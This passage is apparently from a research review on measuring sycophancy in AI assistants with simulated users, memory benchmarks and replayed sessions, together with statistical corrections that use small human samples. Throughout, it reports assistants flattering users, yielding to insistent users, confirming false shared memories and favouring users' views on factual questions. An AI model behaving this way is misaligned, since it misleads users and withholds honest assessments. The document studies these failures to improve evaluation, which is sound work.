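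The choice of simulator affected validation more because the plan specified less of the relevant behaviour. The researchers compared 28 scenarios in which the same assistant passed with the weakest simulator and failed with the strongest, Astra. Astra restated the user's hurt feelings from one message to the next, so an assistant that kept replying with detachment failed repeatedly. It also slipped accusations into factual questions and pressed for blunt verdicts on other people. The weakest simulator asked tidier, more analytical questions.

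Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that their standard results, which use the weakest simulator, probably underestimate validation failures. That would follow if real users were at least as demanding as Astra. But a stronger model doesn't necessarily simulate users more realistically, and the study has no human conversations to compare the simulators against. Real users might mention a hurt once and then drop it, and the figures from Astra would then be too high.

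The benchmark's sycophancy rates also measure how assistants handle difficult users, not how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, or picked at random if that model failed both or neither. Failure rates across eight assistants ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the equation above, these figures are closer to the values of g_k for a persistent user than to the overall rate R.

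### Why agreement among simulators is not enough

If several simulators give the same result, it is tempting to conclude that people would too. But suppose the result from simulator *s* is

R_s = R_p + c + e_s

where *c* is an error that all the simulators share and e_s is the simulator's own. Comparing two simulators cancels R_p and *c*, and leaves only the difference between their own errors. Three simulators could agree perfectly while *c* was enormous.

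The earlier example shows how this might happen if its simulator is replaced with three others. These insist in 1%, 2% and 1% of their moves and express mild doubt in 9%, 10% and 7%. Assistant A then scores between 3.8% and 5.0%, and assistant B between 8.6% and 8.9%. All three simulators give the same ranking and nearly the same scores for each assistant, but both the ranking and the scores are wrong.

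Simulators probably share large errors. In Zerhoudi's study of survey answers, more than half of the variance in the models' errors was common to all of them, and the simulators in FIGS also shared a script. Checking agreement is still useful, because if simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong. The large differences on validation were therefore more informative than the small ones on sycophancy.

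Repeating a test with the same simulator has a similar limit. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 scenarios three times, each assistant's overall sycophancy rate changed by only three to five points, but just 49% to 62% of individual sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict all three times. Averaging single conversations mostly cancels out these differences, but they might not cancel out over a series of sessions, because a user who won the first argument would start the second session with a different plan from one who lost it.

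### Two weeks of real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real histories to test whether g_k changes over a longer period. For about two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student sent an average of 90 messages across 10 different days, all in one continuous conversation.

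The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's history in the prompt. They had adapted the conflicts from forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and every request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

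The model received the history either as the student's actual conversations or as a memory profile that a model had extracted from them. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | With real conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
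| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

These increases change how the models rank. Without history, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five. Adding the increases to the starting rates puts it at about 75% with a memory profile, higher than every model except GPT-4.1 Mini, and makes GPT-5.1 the least sycophantic. Someone choosing the least sycophantic model from tests that always start with an empty conversation would have picked the wrong one for users whose assistant remembers them. The models all date from 2025, so the sizes of the increases are weak evidence about current assistants.

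The totals are approximate because the increases come from a regression. They strictly apply only to students who were neither men nor liberal, although gender and politics made no significant difference. The comparison between the two forms of history is also confounded, because only the memory profile came with an instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user.

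They also tested whether any long text would have the same effect. They joined conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT dialogues about facts and writing tasks, until the text was as long as each student's history. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, that is close to the effect of the real conversations. Llama's figures are harder to compare because the model responded with gibberish to many of the long texts, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of the synthetic histories and 38% of the real ones.

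This part of the study shows that some models become more agreeable after a long conversation about anything. The synthetic text had nothing to do with the 38 students, so the results don't show whether a simulated student's history would have the same effect as the real student's. A simple extension could test this. The researchers could have a simulator play each student for two weeks, then put the same ten questions to the same models with the simulated history in place of the real one.

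Another of their results suggests that the two histories would have different effects. After the two weeks, the students rated how closely the models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. Including a student's conversations in the prompt made no significant difference on average. But students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model had inferred their politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing. Simulated users tend to disclose much more about themselves than people do, so an assistant could learn their opinions and start echoing them sooner than it would with people.

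The students never read the advice on the ten conflicts, so the study measures how a conversation history changes the assistant's response to a fixed question. It does not show whether two weeks of agreeable replies had changed what the students would ask or how readily they would object. The study also used a single continuous conversation, while most chatbots use separate sessions.

### Memories written in advance

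Jain and colleagues did not need a live simulator for their ten questions because the history was already complete. Several benchmarks go further and use synthetic histories, which are far cheaper than histories collected from people and let researchers control exactly what the assistant knows about the user.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark with the same first author as FIGS, gives the assistant 4 to 16 memories, each a short statement about a user, followed by a question. In the 200 test cases that concern sycophancy, the memories include a detail such as a political opinion or a claim to expertise, and the question calls for an objective answer. The assistant fails if the memories lead it to favour the user's view. Half of the 18 models tested failed at least 97.8% of these cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%.

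These rates sound worse than they are, because a case counted as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. If each answer to a case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)³

The share of sycophantic answers could be as low as 72% for a model that failed 97.8% of the cases, and as low as 26% for GPT-5.2. The true shares depend on how much the cases differ in difficulty.

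Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that would cause failures. A model wrote memories and questions, a judge scored how badly other models responded, and the search favoured variations of whatever had worked best. People then checked that each case was plausible. The researchers argue that the sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real use. But a plausible case can be much rarer than its presence in a benchmark suggests, and the search doesn't measure how often real users' memories cause sycophancy.

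The evidence that memory causes the problem is stronger. Sycophancy fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories and asked the same questions. Jain and colleagues' results, which used profiles drawn from real conversations, also support this for three of their five models. But hiding memories also deprives the assistant of helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only the memories most similar in wording to the question, the strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

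*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant uses memories when it should and ignores them when it shouldn't. If a user has fond memories of Sydney, the assistant should still name Canberra as the capital of Australia. If the user asks for a film to suit their taste, it should use what it knows about them. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer that the user's memories favoured 19% of the time when it had no memories, and 32% to 43% of the time with seven different memory systems. The rate was 33% when it was given the whole earlier conversation instead of a memory system, so poor summaries aren't the only cause.

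The benchmark also includes users whose preferences have changed, which is bound to happen in long collaborations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed an outdated preference in 16% of cases with the full conversation available and in 22% to 49% with the memory systems. An assistant that keeps recommending what the user used to like may seem deferential when it has failed to keep track of the change. A researcher who looked only at the final reply could confuse deference with poor tracking.

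*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for a kind of sycophancy that can arise only when the user and assistant share a past. In 200 of its 1,700 questions, the user refers to something that never happened, like the grant applicant who wrongly recalls being advised to ask for a larger budget, and the assistant should decline to confirm it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting these false memories when it had no stored memories, but between 22 and 27 across four memory systems. The related but genuine memories may have made the false ones seem more credible. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 even without stored memories, so memory isn't always the main cause.

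Hu and colleagues report that adding memory reduced overall scores by 26% to 61%. Those scores include sycophancy, but more than three-quarters of the questions test for needless personal references or repetitive answers. On questions that contained a factual error, adding memory lowered GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error from 81 to between 38 and 44.

None of these benchmarks has a user who responds during the main test, but they still use simulated users in other ways. In *MemSyco-Bench*, one model played the user and another the agent to produce histories of about ten turns. *OP-Bench* uses simulated conversations between pairs of speakers over many sessions and treats one speaker in each pair as the assistant. In *PersistBench*, a model wrote the memories directly. If models state a user's beliefs more plainly than people do, the memories will be unusually easy for an assistant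 to notice and follow. *PersistBench* also has a check in which a simulated user leads up to the final question over several turns. The failure rates stayed close to those for single questions, but both tests are artificial and neither involves people.

Within those limits, written memories are a good way to measure how a piece of information changes an assistant's answer. The researcher can ask the same question repeatedly with and without the memory, and attribute the difference to it. This gives a value of g_k for a given history but no estimate of f_k, because someone decided in advance what the user would believe and ask.

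### Replaying real sessions

Researchers can avoid inventing histories by using records of real sessions. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 sessions collected from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, the longest with 2,484 user turns. To test an assistant at some point in a session, the researchers copy the conversation up to that point, add a question, record the answer and discard the copy. The original session is unchanged, so they can ask a different question at the same point or the same question later in the session.

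They used this method to study persona drift, a change in how the assistant presents itself, and did not measure sycophancy. For example, they asked models to name their favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might answer "Python". The researchers scored such answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched an assistant's usual manner, and compared them with answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length. When they tested 23 models on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler.

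The size of the effect is uncertain. In the extended test of all 57 sessions, the main judge model found an average drop of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judge models disagreed about whether the average had dropped at all. In the test with 23 models, most were continuing a conversation in which Claude had written the assistant's side, so some of the drift could come from imitating another model's style.

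The drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterwards. It persisted after compaction, in which the agent replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary to save space. In FIGS, by contrast, sycophancy increased during the conversation. Only 6% of the failures that the researchers could locate were clearest in the first reply, compared with about a third in the fifth. But the simulated users in FIGS kept up the pressure from one message to the next, so either the pressure or the length of the conversation could explain the increase. Copying a real session at several points and making the same objection in each copy would separate the two effects.

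Ding and colleagues also found that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work caused about as much drift as the original session. This resembles the effect of unrelated text in Jain and colleagues' study. Researchers who want to attribute a change in sycophancy to a particular relationship between user and assistant therefore need another user's real history as a control, not just a blank conversation.

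### What a fixed history hides

A replayed history contains a real user's decisions, but like Memora's scripted conversations, it can't change in response to the assistant being tested. If the original assistant praised a weak plan in the first session, the recorded user keeps developing that plan, even if the new assistant would have talked them out of it.

This can hide a large difference between assistants. Suppose, with invented figures, that assistant C flatters the user in 10% of first sessions and assistant D in 60%. In the second session, users who were flattered insist on a bad idea 40% of the time, and the others 10%. Both assistants give in to half of those who insist.

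| | Users who insist in the second session | Second sessions in which the assistant gives in |
|---|---|---|
| C, with live users | 13% | 6.5% |
| D, with live users | 28% | 14% |
| C, replaying D's sessions | 28% | 14% |
| D, replaying its own sessions | 28% | 14% |

With live users, D gives in more than twice as often as C, because its earlier flattery has made more of its users insist. In the replay, both assistants get the users that D produced, so they give in equally often. The replay measures g_k correctly but assigns C the wrong f_k. Written memories cause the same error, because every assistant receives the same user regardless of how it would have treated that user before.

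A live simulated user can react, but only as realistically as the simulator allows. One compromise is to let a simulated user take over from the real one at several points in a record, much as in *UXBench Pro*, and continue for one session each time. The simulator would then start with a real person's history and have less time to drift from that person's behaviour. The method would capture some of the user's immediate reaction to a new assistant but miss any effect that takes several sessions to develop.

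## When simulated results predict human ones, and how to correct them

A developer can use a simulated user to choose between assistants if it ranks them as people would, even if it doesn't act like a person. The best evidence that this can work is SimulatorArena, a benchmark that Dou and colleagues built from 909 conversations between people and nine assistants.

### Ranking tutors and writing assistants

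In 450 of the conversations, a participant worked through a maths problem with a tutor. In the other 459, a participant wrote an email, blog post or creative piece with a writing assistant. Participants picked their own problem or topic. Afterwards they rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Those in the maths task also submitted their solution, and those in the writing task rated the finished document.

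GPT-4o then played each participant in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the result. The basic simulator knew only the task and the relevant background. Other versions added a profile with up to three parts: what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote (spelling, slang and sentence fragments) and how they interacted (how fully they answered and how often they asked for clarification). Some versions also limited message length. A profile with only interaction style worked best for tutoring, and the full profile worked best for documents.

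Dou and colleagues divided each task's conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They compared the average simulated and human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Correlation with people's ratings | Maths, no profile | Maths, best profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
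| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The results for the 27 groups are impressive. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Simulating the person as well lowered the correlation by only 0.06 for tutoring, but by 0.19 for documents. A simulated conversation with the best profile cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 or $6.50 for a human one, and Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants this way. But their experiments used about $50,000 of computing, five times the cost of the human data, so building and checking a simulator saves money only if researchers reuse it many times.

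The correlations are probably somewhat too high. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then re-enacted, so a profile that mentions a student's frustration may already indicate how well the tutor did. The researchers also chose the best of eleven versions using the same 27 groups. Even without these problems, a correlation of 0.77 over 27 groups has a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

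The low correlation for the nine writing assistants is weaker evidence against the simulators than it seems, because people gave seven of the assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and the order of those seven may be mostly chance. Pearson's correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps between ratings, was 0.93, because people and simulators both gave low ratings to the two weakest models. The tutors' ratings ranged more widely, from 5.6 to 8.4, and every version of the simulator ranked the tutors much as people did. The study therefore shows that simulated users can separate good assistants from bad ones, but not that they can rank several good ones. Agreement on single conversations was low, as it was for individuals in PRISM-X.

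Each of these conversations took place in one session, and the ratings measured quality, not sycophancy. If people rate a flattering assistant highly, a simulator that predicts their ratings perfectly will too.

Later work supports the finding on rankings but raises doubts about why it holds. *EIBench* (2026) ranked assistants by how well they managed a simulated user's emotions. Each of its two simulators favoured the assistant built on its own model. With those assistants removed, the two simulated rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. One would expect this if the simulators shared some errors. Human judges seemed to give more weight to phrases that put the assistant on the user's side, such as "let's figure this out together".

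How realistically a simulator behaves is also only weakly related to how accurately it ranks systems. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compared simulators of people using search engines. When its two datasets were pooled, no measure of realism correlated more strongly than 0.43 with how well a simulator ranked search systems. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 search systems in fairly good agreement with the US standards institute NIST (a Kendall's tau of 0.66), and attributes this to the model's skill at judging relevance, not to its persona. In SimulatorArena's document tasks, the simulator that best predicted people's ratings was much easier to tell from a real user than several of the others.

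A simulator can thus rank assistants well because it judges answers well. This skill helps less in a test of sycophancy, where the result depends on whether the user objects, and it may also help less when the assistant adapts over time. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people and GPT-4o repeatedly use a tool that learned their writing preferences, and found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate people's behaviour.

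### Adding a small human study

An inaccurate simulator is still useful if a researcher can measure its error. Suppose that simulated users complete a large set of scenarios and people complete a random sample of the same set. Let Ȳ_n be the average result for people on their *n* scenarios, X̄_n the average for simulated users on those same scenarios, and X̄_N the average for simulated users on *N* others. The corrected estimate is

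X̄_N + ( Ȳ_n − X̄_n )

For example, an assistant might give in to simulated users in 8% of 2,000 scenarios. On 100 further scenarios, it gives in to simulated users 7% of the time and to people 15% of the time. The corrected rate is 8% + (15% − 7%) = 16%. The simulator's average error cancels out, however large it is, because it appears in both simulated rates, X̄_N and X̄_n.

The correction removes bias but can add noise. Let σ_Y and σ_X be the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and *r* the correlation between them across matched scenarios. The variance of the corrected estimate is

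σ_X² / N + ( σ_Y² + σ_X² − 2 r σ_Y σ_X ) / n

The first term almost disappears when *N* is large. If the two standard deviations are equal, the rest equals 2(1 − r)σ_Y²/n, compared with σ_Y²/n for the human study alone. The correction therefore reduces the variance only if *r* is above 0.5. At *r* = 0.3, it makes the variance 40% larger, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation.

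Giving the simulated results a weight λ solves this problem:

Ȳ_n + λ ( X̄_N − X̄_n )

A weight of 0 uses only the human data, and a weight of 1 is the plain correction. With a large *N*, the variance is

( σ_Y² + λ² σ_X² − 2 λ r σ_Y σ_X ) / n

which is smallest when λ = r σ_Y / σ_X. Substituting that value gives σ_Y²(1 − r²)/n, the variance of a purely human study with

n / (1 − r²)

people. Statisticians call this technique control variates. Prediction-powered inference applies it to predictions from a model, and Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss its use with simulated participants. The table shows how many people a study of 100 is worth, assuming equal standard deviations.

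| Correlation *r* | Plain correction, many simulated runs | Best weight, many simulated runs | Best weight, 1,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 | 239 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 | 379 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of sample size. The number of people a study needs falls by a fraction of about r². In simulations, its formulas became noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 human results.

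This formula requires the correlation between individual people and their simulated counterparts, but SimulatorArena's 0.77 is a correlation between group averages. The Pearson correlation for single conversations was about 0.40 in both tasks, which would make 100 human conversations equivalent to 119, rather than the 246 calculated from 0.77. Even 119 may be too high, because some of the correlation only reflects the difference between good and bad assistants, which doesn't help estimate the average for one assistant.

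### What corrections have achieved so far

Published gains are similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and others that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and others applied the method to two large social surveys, using 100 human responses, and gained up to 14%. Both results imply a correlation of about 0.35. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) also estimates the bias in simulated participants from a small matched human sample, then subtracts it.

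At that correlation, simulation might not save money. The six-week study priced in the first section would need 450 people at $360 each. With *r* = 0.35 and ten extra simulated users for every person, 400 people would give the same precision, saving $18,000. But each person's 18 hours of work is equivalent to about 54 SimulatorArena conversations, which would cost $5.40 at 10 cents each, so the 4,400 simulated users would cost almost $24,000. With *r* = 0.8, about 190 people would be enough, and $11,000 of simulation would save $94,000. Cheaper models would improve the net savings in both cases, but a better simulator would improve them much more.

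Another approach is to learn how simulated results relate to human ones and use that relationship to convert new simulated results. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, tried this on 417 old headline tests from the website Upworthy. Phrasing a headline as a question reduced the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two most flexible conversions raised the estimated fall to 0.072 and 0.079 points. These estimates still missed about a third of the effect, though Persson and colleagues say they close the gap because the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

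This approach assumes that the relationship between simulated and human results stays the same in the new case. Zerhoudi found some support for that in survey answers, where subtracting the average error measured in seven countries reduced the error in five others from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction helped much more on questions where the error had been similar across the first seven countries.

For sycophancy, a correction measured with one assistant may not work for another, because the objections that simulated users fail to raise distort some assistants' scores far more than others'. The human sample should therefore include every assistant the researcher wants to compare.

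### One person, one observation

In a long collaboration, it is tempting to treat every message as a separate observation. Fifty people who each send eight messages in each of 12 sessions produce 4,800 messages. But messages from the same person tend to be alike. If ρ is the correlation between two observations from one person, and each person supplies *m* of them, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

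1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 130 people each responded to two moral dilemmas, and ρ was 0.227. Their 260 answers were therefore worth about 212 independent ones. If the 4,800 messages had the same ρ, they would be worth only 213 independent ones, and treating them all as independent would make the margin of error almost five times too small.

Human messages also can't be matched to simulated ones, because by the fortieth message a person and their simulated counterpart have had different conversations with the assistant. They share only the starting profile and task. The unit of comparison should therefore be a person's whole series of sessions, summarised in one number, such as the share of sessions in which the assistant gave in or whether a flaw remained in the final plan. The simulated result is the same measure for the counterpart's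 series.

Simulated series vary a lot by chance, which lowers *r*. Researchers can reduce this noise by running each simulated person several times and averaging the results. Persson and colleagues suggest that 5 to 10 runs are often enough. If half of the variance in single runs is noise, averaging ten runs raises *r* from 0.35 to 0.47. Using the simulated results then makes estimates from 100 people as precise as estimates from 129 people without them, instead of 114.

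Dropout is more difficult, because the correction assumes that the people in the human sample are a random selection. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) meets this requirement by drawing cases for human labelling at random within each condition. In a six-week study, random selection at the start doesn't guarantee a random group at the end. With the plain correction, the bias is

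E[ Y − X | finished ] − E[ Y − X ]

where *Y* is a person's result, *X* is their simulated counterpart's and E means the average. Dropout does no harm if the simulator is equally wrong about those who finish and those who leave, but that is unlikely if people leave because of something that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

Suppose that 30% of users often insist on bad ideas, and the assistant gives in to them in 30% of their sessions. It gives in to everyone else in 10%, so the true average is 16%. If half of the insistent users get annoyed and leave, the average among those who finish is 13.5%. If the simulated rate is 8% for both kinds of user, the corrected estimate is also 13.5%, and recruiting more people would make it more precise without removing the error.

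Counting each remaining insistent user twice would restore the 16%. This works if the researcher recorded who was insistent before anyone left, and if the insistent users who stayed resemble those who left. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and others that combines such weights with a model of the results, and is valid if either the weights or the model is correct. It is safer to also follow up with people who leave, and to report leaving as a separate result.

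### A protocol for long collaborations

These steps would let a researcher use simulated users without relying on them blindly.

1. State the claim before running anything, including the users, the number of sessions and the outcome. An example is "over 12 sessions, assistant B gives in to office workers less often than assistant A." The human study should last as long as the claim does. As Persson and colleagues point out, predicting long-term outcomes from short simulated ones requires two leaps, from simulated users to people and from the short term to the long term.

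2. Choose the standard of agreement that the claim needs. The example above needs only agreement on rankings. Identifying which users are at risk would need agreement on individuals, which a correction to an average can't provide.

3. Vary the simulator, because the choice of model alone can change the results, as *Lost in Simulation* found. The simulators should include a fine-tuned one and should differ in how often they object, since several role-played models may share the same error. Each simulated user also needs a fixed background. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a simulated experiment is really an observational study, and a model that has to invent a user's background might invent a different kind of person for each assistant.

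4. Have people do a random sample of easy and hard tasks with every assistant. Sort the tasks by difficulty using separate simulated runs. If hard tasks are twice as likely to enter the sample, each should count half as much in the average. Zhou and colleagues also recommend validation with people. Disagreement among simulators can suggest where to add more people, but it can't replace the random sample. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of wrong results among those that the data could settle fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

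5. Keep separate human data for tuning and testing. People whose conversations helped to write the prompts, train the simulator or choose the best version should not supply the correction or the final check. Past experiments can provide extra test data. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated results with 55 old tests on a food recommendation platform, and gives each simulated user only information from before the test began.

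6. Report whether the ranking held, along with the human, simulated and corrected results for each assistant, the correlation *r* and the number of people who left. The size of the human sample matters here, because a small one can easily get the order wrong. In the previous section's invented example, assistant A gave in to people 15.2% of the time and assistant B 11.6%. If users have fixed habits, a purely human study would need about 360 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference over 12 sessions. A simulator with *r* = 0.35 would reduce this to about 310, and one with *r* = 0.8 to about 130. If a study is too small to separate the assistants, the researcher should report that it left the ranking unresolved, even if the simulated and human orders happen to match.
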